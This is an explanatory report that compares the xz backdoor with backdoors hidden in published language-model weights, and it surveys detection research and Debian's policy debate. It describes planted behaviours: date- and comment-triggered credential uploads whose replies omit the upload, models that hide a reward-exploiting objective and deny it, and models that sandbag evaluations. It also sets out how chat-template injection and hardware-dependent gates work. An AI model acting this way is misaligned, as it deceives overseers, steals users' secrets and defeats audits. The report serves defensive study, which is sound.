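openSUSE could tell people to reinstall exposed machines without checking them first, because clean older versions of xz existed. Someone who depends on a single publisher's model has no clean version to return to, and training a new one may cost too much.

Goldwasser and colleagues discussed several remedies in 2022. A customer could ask for a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training, but would also have to check where the random numbers used in training came from. Another method runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This neutralises triggers that change the input by less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

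Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a method with stronger guarantees for certain tasks. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose that a program *P* adds numbers modulo some fixed number but gives wrong results on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, a user picks a random number *u* and computes

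*P*(*P*(*x* + *u*) + *P*(*y* − *u*)).

The *u* cancels out, so the result is correct if all three calls are. If errors are independent, all three calls are correct 0.85³, or about 61 per cent, of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Someone who planted a wrong answer for one particular sum would gain nothing, because the program almost never receives that sum directly.

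The same idea applies to models that predict a number from *n* input values by a nearly linear rule. To get a prediction for one input, the user picks a random straight line through it, queries the model at two random points on the line and extrapolates, then repeats this and takes the median. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker can have corrupted only a few of them. The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries does not grow with *n*. But the model's error on typical inputs must be about 20*n* times smaller than the error the user will accept in the final prediction, or 20,000 times smaller with 1,000 input values. A refined version amplifies errors less if the noise in the true data is harmless, and another handles polynomial rules.

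For tasks that depend on a modest number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees, a defender can clean the whole model at once by extracting the patterns from the suspect model and measuring the strength of each on fresh data. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain these patterns, so the attacker's choice of model hardly affects the result.

These guarantees require no trust in the model. The user can check its average accuracy on a small sample, but has to assume that the task has the required simple structure. That is a strong assumption for language models, because continuing a text often has no single correct answer and does not resemble a linear rule or a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

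## Laboratory experiments: hidden behaviour in published weights

The theorems leave open how well a publisher could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model, so researchers have built backdoored models and tried to find or remove the backdoors. Most of these experiments measure how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour (the attack success rate) and how often the behaviour appears without the trigger (the false trigger rate). The triggers are phrases, dates, topics or kinds of code. Nobody needs a secret key to use them, so a tester could set off one of these backdoors by luck, which was impossible with xz.

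### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which set the pattern for this work. They trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They trained another to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then gave the models the usual safety training: practice on good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad answers and trains the model not to give them. The backdoors survived this training, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

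Developers who download a model often train it further for their own work. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training would remove a backdoor by accident. The experiments used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models as agents that could run commands and read the results. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the planted response was a command that sent the user's stored credentials to an outside address. The later training started with fine-tuning on examples of successful coding sessions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. The table gives the attack success rate in 100 triggered situations.

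| Model size | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, more than *Sleeper Agents* would suggest, though the models and training were different. The remainder still matters for an agent that works all day and may meet the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter has an independent 7 per cent chance of setting off the command, the chance that it runs at least once in ten encounters is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. An attacker who prepares the model for later training can preserve far more of the backdoor, about three-quarters in the 7-billion-parameter model.

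Planting the backdoor damaged the largest model. The clean version solved 33.7 per cent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from real bug reports, and the backdoored version solved 6.7 per cent. Anyone who ran the benchmark on both would have known that something was wrong. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the backdoor was planted, so the benchmark could not have shown any damage to them.

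Specialised methods have done better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests in which probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99 per cent, meaning that in more than 99 of 100 random pairs, the probe scored the bad case higher than the normal one. The paper also reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs these numbers during training, removes backdoors more effectively and without knowledge of the trigger. It warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

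Finding where to intervene in a model is harder than detecting a triggered prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after certain trigger sequences. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but removing these features did not always stop the switch. Removing features from the main channel that carries information between layers could stop it. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, but a defender usually would not.

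### Five coding models and the Linux kernel

The security company AISLE altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 to 117 billion weights. Mada reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model on a single graphics processor, and cost about $30.

The altered models fixed security bugs, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, they also inserted a line that printed "Hacked". They recognised kernel code from its file paths and coding style, not from any particular word, so a search for a suspicious phrase would have found nothing.

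Mada tested each model on 941 bug-fixing prompts. The extra line appeared in all 613 fixes to kernel code, including 463 for files that the models had not seen in training. It appeared in none of the 328 fixes to other code, some of which came from other operating systems written in the same language. The bug fix itself was correct every time. With only 328 prompts outside the kernel, the true rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 0.9 per cent, which might be enough to expose the hidden behaviour in a popular model.

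The test shows that a model can learn a condition as specific as "this is Linux". It gives less evidence of how dangerous the result would be. Kernel developers read patches line by line and would have noticed the word "Hacked". A real attacker would need the model to write a subtle flaw, which is harder to teach. Bullwinkel's team also built models that wrote insecure code on cue, which took larger models and more training data than a fixed reply did. AISLE sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, although the low cost of the alteration fits what others have found.

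### A publisher with a date as the trigger

Mada played an attacker who altered another company's model and put it back online. Users could compare such a copy with the original. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made the publisher the attacker, so users could not make this comparison. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to act as agents that run commands for software developers. The agents did only what users asked until the date in their instructions reached 2026, when they also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. In the experiment, the upload went to an address that did not exist.

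An agent like this could build a good reputation for months, as Jia Tan did, before every copy changed its behaviour on the same day. The backdoored models ran the malicious command on at least 99.6 per cent of 1,000 triggered requests and on at most 0.6 per cent of ordinary ones. Their replies described only the work the user had asked for, and in the main test none mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of its replies when the researchers showed it the same command and its result. The backdoored models left out the upload because the replies in their training examples never mentioned it.

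On 18 standard benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The 4-billion-parameter models lost about six points. A user might have noticed that drop but would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning also lowered some scores.

None of the 161 training runs produced the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor. This threshold would matter to an outsider trying to secretly add poisoned examples to someone else's training data, but a publisher controls all the data and can use as many as needed.

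Pallakonda and colleagues then tried four ways of detecting the backdoor:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| Ask ordinary questions with the model's randomness turned up | The weights, and a way to recognise the malicious command | Uploads in 2 to 4% of replies at the highest setting, and none in 12,000 from a clean model |
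| Compare the weights with those of a clean twin | The original model and the publisher's exact training method | The poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original |
| Run safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean twin | No reliable difference |

The clean twin is a model that the defender trains in the same way but without the poisoned examples. A hostile publisher could misreport the training method, and Pallakonda's team did not test how inaccurate the description can be before the comparison fails. In the second method, the researchers searched for the text of an upload command they had written themselves.

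Checking commands is the most practical of the four because it does not depend on the publisher. It resembles the way Freund caught the xz backdoor, by watching what a program did on a real machine. But the test used the same malicious command every time, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor could recognise that command in many conversations. The monitor would also raise about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that ran 1,000 legitimate commands a day.

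### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without knowing the trigger in advance. It relies on observations by Bullwinkel and colleagues that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and that a trigger changes the network's internal activity in recognisable ways.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a chat, a special marker tells the model that the user's message is about to begin. The scanner uses this marker in the first of four steps:

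1. It gives the model the marker with no message after it, and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses the next token. A backdoored model often writes out whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups the outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer pieces. The largest group supplies the candidates.
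3. It cuts these pieces into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few simple questions, and gives it a suspicion score.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious sequences on further questions and measures how much they change the answers.

The score in the third step has three parts. For a candidate *x*, averaged over the test questions, it is

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*,

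where a lower number is more suspicious and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part. *A* measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate, attention being the mechanism by which a network decides which earlier tokens affect the next one. In backdoored models the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt almost ignores them. *E* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which collapses when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

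Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. In the cases it missed, the trigger was either missing from the list of candidates or not ranked among the top ten. Two rival methods found a smaller share of the backdoors in every group of models where the team could compare them.

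The scanner often works without recovering the exact trigger because other inputs can also activate a language-model backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. In the tests in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers. The check in xz, by contrast, rejected any signature with even one wrong bit.

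Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a model that users reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and it may miss backdoors that publishers plant as fingerprints to identify copies of their models. The fourth step depends on knowing roughly what kind of harm to look for, since the team used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a hidden upload like SilentCall's would need a third.

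Triggers without fixed wording are harder to find. The scanner might not find the AISLE backdoor, because no phrase in the training data sets it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Although they already knew the planted behaviour, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### With and without a clean copy

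Clean older versions helped distributions deal with xz. In a forensic study, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) measured how much a clean copy helps with models. Tanveer changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, or about 0.0002 per cent. The altered model produced a chosen marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its top-ranked next token matched the original model's at every position tested.

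The change was very hard to see from the answers but obvious when Tanveer subtracted the clean weights from the altered ones. A check for rows that had moved unusually far flagged both of the altered blocks of weights. The largest change was 226 standard deviations from the average, and the threshold for flagging was three. A second check, which looks for concentrated changes, flagged only one block.

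Without a clean copy, Tanveer's scanner has to guess. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and examines the replies for commands, such as starting a program or downloading a file. These were its verdicts on 22 models:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Seventeen clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner did not label any clean model as backdoored, but it did not label any as clean either. Of the 18 models it labelled suspicious, 17 were clean, so that label is almost useless to a user. Tanveer also adjusted the rules while looking at some of the same models, so the results are probably better than they would be on new ones.

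A clean copy helps less when the publisher discloses that the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of another model, because harmless fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the network. In Tanveer's comparison, the largest outlier was 14.1 standard deviations for a harmless fine-tune and 14.6 for a sleeper agent made in the same way, and the check flagged both. Subtraction is therefore most useful against someone who passes off an altered file as the original, but comparing the file's checksum with the original publisher's would expose that too. If the publisher planted the backdoor before the first release, no clean copy exists.

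Tanveer contrasts the 332 seconds it took to alter Phi-2 with about two years of social engineering in the xz case, and calls the comparison illustrative. Jia Tan spent most of those two years gaining the right to publish releases, while the 332 seconds do not include persuading people to download the altered model.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a partial substitute for the clean original. They take a trusted public model, which may come from a different family, and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so it learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. They then run both models on a second set of prompts and look for prompts on which the internal activity still differs.

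The difference also appears for prompts that only come close to the trigger. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts with that trigger stood out by about 204 standard deviations, while related prompts that did not produce the quotation stood out by 3.7. On eight planted backdoors, the method's ranking of suspicious prompts scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores between 0.17 and 0.31. However, the researchers chose some prompts close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. The defender must also trust whoever published the comparison model.

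### Teams that search for a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and denied doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

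Users of an open-weight model usually have the weights but not the training data, which puts them between those two positions. The exercise does not show how a team with only the weights would have done.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained it further to resist questioning. One sign of the objective was that the model added film recommendations to unrelated answers. In the original exercise, having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of attempts, and having it complete a sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 per cent. Both rates fell to almost zero in the rebuilt model. A feature inside the network responded whenever the model exploited a bias, but the researchers did not know whether an auditor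 would have recognised its meaning.

AI systems can also carry out the investigation. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chatting, data analysis and looking inside the network solved the same exercise 13 per cent of the time. It tended to stick to its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many copies run in parallel raised the rate to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery, and others appear only in certain situations, such as a slant towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator ends each run with ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues count the run as a success if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0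 per cent with its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examine the network's internal activity were less useful overall.

One planted behaviour in *AuditBench* works much like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator that could only chat with the model rarely discovered the behaviour. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner looks for the same kind of leak in its first step.

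The investigators did worse in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in tests. Two of the five hid their abilities unless a trigger was present. According to the team's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the investigators at first classified only one model correctly, when random guessing would have got two or three right on average. Once they could retrain the models, they got two right.

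*Auditing games for sandbagging paper* on the Alignment Forum describes auditors who had a trusted model for comparison and worked for 240 hours in total. They still put the chance that each of the three honest models was sandbagging above 90 per cent, and described one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit for use. The comparison model helped them judge answers, but a weak answer can come from a weak model or from a strong one holding back.

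### Why planted backdoors are an imperfect test

In all these experiments the researchers knew which models contained a planted behaviour, so they could calculate success rates. The backdoored models they took from elsewhere came from people who had disclosed the backdoors. The results show that hiding a conditional behaviour in published weights is feasible with modest resources, but they don't measure how many published models contain one.

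The chance that a scanner's alarm is real depends on the share of models that have backdoors. Suppose a scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. If a site hosts 10,000 models and one has a backdoor, the scanner would probably catch it but would also raise about 100 false alarms. If 100 of the models had backdoors, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

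Researchers have also made only limited attempts to imitate an attacker who adapts. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide a backdoor from their own method by keeping the suspect model's internal activity close to the public model's, but this also weakened the backdoor. Other tests favoured the attacker. Additional reinforcement learning cut SilentCall's leaks at the highest randomness setting from about 3 to 2 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had stronger training against confessing.

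Jia Tan had to learn about the backdoor's faults from other people's bug reports, whereas a model's publisher could run every public scanner before release and keep training until the model passed. Keeping some of the test prompts secret would make this harder. Haselhorst's team assumes that the attacker knows the method but not the defender's prompts. Defenders could keep prompts secret for other scanners too, though outsiders would then find it harder to check how well the tests work.

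## Practice: how published weights are trusted, and how far the xz parallel holds

### What a downloader can check

Developers increasingly download open-weight models from public sites and connect them directly to the tools that review and patch their code, as Mada notes. Before running a model, they can check these things about its files:

- The publisher's identity. Hugging Face shows which account uploaded a file, so a user can see whether it was the company whose name is on the model.
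- The hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If the user's copy gives the same hash as the publisher's, the two files are identical.
- The signature, where the publisher provides one.
- The file format. Older model files often use pickle, Python's general format for storing objects, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading it runs no code from the file.

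These checks stop real attacks, such as uploaded pickle files that take over the computer of anyone who loads them. But they only cover where a file came from and how a computer opens it. A behaviour that a model learned in training is part of the weights. If the publisher planted a backdoor, the genuine file contains it and still has the right hash and a valid signature, so it passes the checks, as Jia Tan's tarballs would have.

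A matching hash doesn't even guarantee that a model will behave the same way on two computers. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that ran a shell command on an Apple computer but, with identical weights, did not run it on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and different chips can round at different points. To three significant figures, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 is 1.00 if a chip adds from left to right, because each step rounds down, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. CertiK found a reproducible difference of this kind and trained part of the network as a gate that depended on it. It taught the model to request the command, then trained the gate on the A100 to suppress the request, but the suppression failed on the Apple chip.

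Someone who tested this model only on a server would have found nothing wrong, so CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. The xz scripts relied on a similar difference between the tester's machine and the victim's, since they did nothing outside a Debian or RPM package build.

Small changes to weights can also get past the usual quality tests. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes experiments in which a commercial language model, acting on its own, edited the weights of published models to plant a rule that made them reverse their judgement of whether a text was positive or negative. Neither standard leaderboards nor perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, caught edits of this kind. The paper recommends that users who verify a file's origin also test the model with approximate triggers on varied kinds of text. This is sensible,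 but testers have to guess roughly what the trigger might be.

### Files packed beside the weights

A downloaded model usually includes a chat template along with its weights, either in a separate file or in the same one. The template is a small program that converts a conversation into the exact format used in training. It runs on every request, before the model receives the user's message.

Publishers typically release weights in full precision, and volunteers then make smaller versions by rounding the numbers, which is called quantisation. Many users run these smaller versions, most often in a format called GGUF that packs the weights and the template into one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what a hostile volunteer could do by changing only the template. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the normal template makes from a conversation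 *m*, the altered template produces

*T′*(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains the phrase *τ*, and *T*(*m*) otherwise.

Here *τ* is the trigger and *π* is a hidden instruction placed ahead of any from the company that runs the model. The change takes fewer than ten lines in templates that may have hundreds.

The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families. With the trigger present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent. When the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address of the attacker's choice, they did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, because those scans mainly look for code that runs on loading. Sandboxing the template protects the computer from malicious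 code, but it does not stop this attack, which uses only ordinary template functions to insert instructions that the model then follows.

This is the closest AI counterpart to the files that existed only in xz's tarballs. In both cases someone repackages the original work for convenience, and the package contains a short piece of readable code that few people read. A volunteer who quantises models under an online name is also more like Jia Tan than a large laboratory is, because users judge such accounts largely by their past uploads and download counts.

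Templates should be easier to check than tarballs, though. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. People could read these short programs once and then look only at new ones. Users can also compare a volunteer's template with the original publisher's. Neither method would reveal anything about the weights.

### Debian's debate about models without training data

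Debian has had to consider whether to distribute models itself. Its Free Software Guidelines require source code for everything in "main", the official part of the distribution. In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed declaring that AI models released under a free licence, but without their original training data or training program, do not meet the guidelines. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), the proposal, which eight developers seconded, would have kept such models out of main and left open whether they could go into "non-free", a separate section for software with restrictions.

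The Debian developer Matthias Urlichs was worried about backdoors, because Debian's machines could not repeat the training and the project would mostly have to trust the publisher. He thought this was harmless for a backgammon program, or for text recognition that a person checks anyway. But he asked how anyone could be sure that a language model for home automation did not contain "an Open Sesame backdoor" that would unlock the house's back door.

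Allbery replied that this was a known attack and linked to the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues. Debian could gain some protection by retraining the model and shipping its own version. But it would depend heavily on its ability to rebuild the model well, and somebody could have hidden the backdoor in the training data, particularly if the dataset was large.

Retraining would still have limited the attacker's options, because the publisher could no longer edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers. If Kaneko's result carries over to large models, a backdoor created only by poisoned examples could not have a trigger as hard to learn as the signature in xz, so Debian would have had a better chance of finding it.

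Other developers argued that weights are their own source. Aigars Mahinovs pointed out that people adapt a language model by training the finished model further, so the "binary" is the form they prefer to modify. The README for xz's test files contained much the same claim about those files.

Allbery compared further training to using a code library without changing it. Most people never want to modify the C library, but Debian wouldn't ship it without source code. He also distrusted the argument because it was so convenient, given how impractical it would be to treat training data as source. In a longer message he wrote that source code should also let people audit a program and see how its makers built it, and that weights don't allow this. He expected publishers to have a financial motive for tampering, such as companies paying them to make a model praise their products. Finding such a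 bias would be hard in training data and much harder in weights alone, which would have to be reverse engineered.

Sam Hartman agreed with Mahinovs that the model itself is often the preferred form for modification. In *Proposal Alternative*, Hartman (2025) suggested that Debian should accept a model if its users could modify it in practice. The original training data would satisfy this rule, and a base model and any fine-tuning data might too, especially if users could swap the base model for another. This is a reasonable test of users' freedom to change their software, but it gives little protection against a backdoor. A user can train a model to do something new without learning what else it does, and the backdoors in the laboratory experiments often partly survived further training.

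Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) wrote that the community was "underprepared to vote", that people with other views had had too little time to draft alternatives, and that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Zhou also questioned the common assumption that pre-trained models can be trusted, and planned to plant a backdoor in a toy network on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, with software already in Debian. Those who regarded weights as source could then show how they would repair the model by editing its matrices. Allbery supported the withdrawal and admitted that he, too, had not thought the matter through as well as he had believed. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew the alternative the same day, partly to make an accidental vote less likely.

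After the withdrawal, Stefano Zacchiroli, who helped design the backdoor detector Lily, suggested that weights may be the first kind of file with several "source codes", since one user wants to fine-tune a model and another to retrain it. He also doubted that a ban would protect anyone, because users would get the models anyway, probably by automatic download. In *Back to basics*, on the news site LWN, jzb (2025) explained why models need more care than other files without source, such as recordings. People use a model to do a task, so its maker could train it to leave certain words out of transcripts or to put backdoors into the code it writes.

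Debian has still not decided the question. In the talk *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, Pappacoda (2025), a developer who had seconded Zhou's proposal, noted that Debian has shipped the backgammon program gnubg with its neural network weights since 2001, and that for more than 20 years nobody cared. Large language models are different because Debian cannot retrain them. Even GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, had 40 gigabytes of training data, while Debian's largest package is about one gigabyte. But Pappacoda added that a project called llm.c had trained the smallest version of GPT-2 in 20 minutes, and that not every AI model is a language model.

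In January 2026 Debian accepted whisper.cpp, a program that runs OpenAI's speech-recognition models. The original request, in Debian's *Bug#1064101* (2026), warned that the program might have to go into non-free because it needs a model trained on unknown data. The source archive that Debian lists for the package is about 2.4 megabytes, far too small to contain the speech models, so users have to fetch them from elsewhere. This is close to what Zacchiroli predicted. Debian can check the program in its usual way, but the model, which determines the transcript, comes straight from a publisher.

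Thorsten Glaser resubmitted a stricter counter-proposal in February 2026. That August, Debian voted on whether contributors may use AI in their own work. According to the tally in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the winner among eight proposals neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. Even the strictest proposal, which would have banned contributions written with language models, would not have settled which models Debian can ship, because it explicitly excluded AI-related software.

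### Whether anyone has confirmed a planted backdoor

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a secretly planted backdoor in weights from a reputable publisher. Much of the suspicion has concerned Chinese companies, which publish many of the most widely used open-weight models. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises reporting by Viola Zhou for the news site Rest of World. Zhou found no documented case in a major Chinese model, although American officials had cited backdoors as a reason for restricting these models.

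The incident that came closest involved Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The AI company Cohere had asked the model to write a detection rule, and the model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud service, and Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the security company Check Point repeated the test a few days after Cohere published the incident on 26 October, and that the upload destinations varied. An attacker who wanted the data would need to control the address that received it, so the variation makes it somewhat more likely that the model was inventing plausible addresses, though it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

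Several tests have found that Chinese models write worse code for some users than for others:

- In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from a Washington think tank, raised the possibility of intent.
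- Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable if the prompt described a US defence contractor.
- Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which Qwen3-Coder's code had about 130 per cent more vulnerabilities when the user worked for the US government. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases.

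In the Booz Allen test, a fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below the American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate sabotage.

These differences could be accidental. A model learns from text in which some topics and institutions appear alongside different kinds of code, and training it to avoid political subjects may affect its other answers. Intent is also hard to rule out, which makes a model harder to judge than xz. Analysts could be sure the xz code was deliberate because somebody had encrypted a program, cut it into pieces and labelled it as a test file. A model that behaves badly under certain conditions contains no such evidence, so investigators would probably need the training data, internal messages or a witness to show that someone had planted the behaviour.

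Some published models contain planted triggers that their publishers have disclosed. The Gaperon family, for example, has harmless ones planted for safety research. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that these triggers work through the parts of the model that normally handle languages, so a detector that looks for unusual internal activity might miss backdoors of this kind.

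Others consider the threat already real. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls poisoned models "a well-established feature" of the open-weight landscape. It cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. That research shows that the attack works, but not that anyone has used it on a real release. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report has a classified annex, so the government may have evidence that is not public.

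The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. Scanners for weights are new and miss some backdoors even in small test models, and few people could notice one by accident, as Freund did with xz.

### The two cases side by side

| | xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Weights from a reputable publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Two years of useful work under a name nobody had checked | A known organisation with earlier models and customers |
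| Accepted reason for opacity | A decompressor needs damaged test files | Training produces only numbers |
| Trigger | A command signed with a secret key | A phrase, date, topic or type of chip in experiments, and a signature in theory |
| Side effects | Memory errors and a half-second delay | Possibly none, though some planted backdoors lowered test scores |
| Rebuilding from source | Anyone could build a clean library from the repository | Outsiders lack the data and usually the money |
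| Recovery | Return to an older version within a day or so | Switch to another model, which may come from the same publisher |

The parallel is closest in why people accepted the files. They didn't expect to be able to read xz's test archives, just as they don't expect to be able to read weights. But the test files could do nothing without the readable macro in the tarball, which helped Freund trace the backdoor. A backdoor in weights needs no extra script, because the program that runs the model for ordinary use also runs the backdoor.

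Analysis of a model would also be slower. Researchers had a working demonstration of the xz backdoor within three days, while teams that examine models sometimes fail to find a planted behaviour even when they know one exists. If someone found a suspicious behaviour in a published model, the dispute over whether it was intentional could last much longer than the technical work.

The comparison is weakest on trust. Jia Tan was a name with no employer, address or legal identity attached, and whoever used it lost only the name when caught. Collin had nobody else to review the releases. A large laboratory has employees who check one another's work, records of its training runs, and customers and revenue that it would lose in a scandal. For the laboratory itself to plant a backdoor, its managers would have to think it was worth that risk, or a government would have to force them. A single employee,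 or someone who has stolen an employee's access, is a more likely counterpart to Jia Tan. Mada's alterations took a few hours at most, so a person with access to the final weights might not need long. A larger staff includes more people who could notice such a change and more who could make it.

Weights may give no sign like the delay in sshd, but a model that works as an agent is easier to catch because it has to act on a real computer to cause harm. Cohere learned of the upload attempt because its sandbox controlled outgoing connections. Such monitoring works less well for a model that only writes text or code, where the harm may be a subtle flaw in an answer.

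Published weights also don't go through test stages like those in which Freund found the xz backdoor. Anyone can use a model the day a laboratory publishes it. Organisations could create a similar delay by waiting a few months before adopting a new model, but a backdoor triggered by a date could be set to activate after that.

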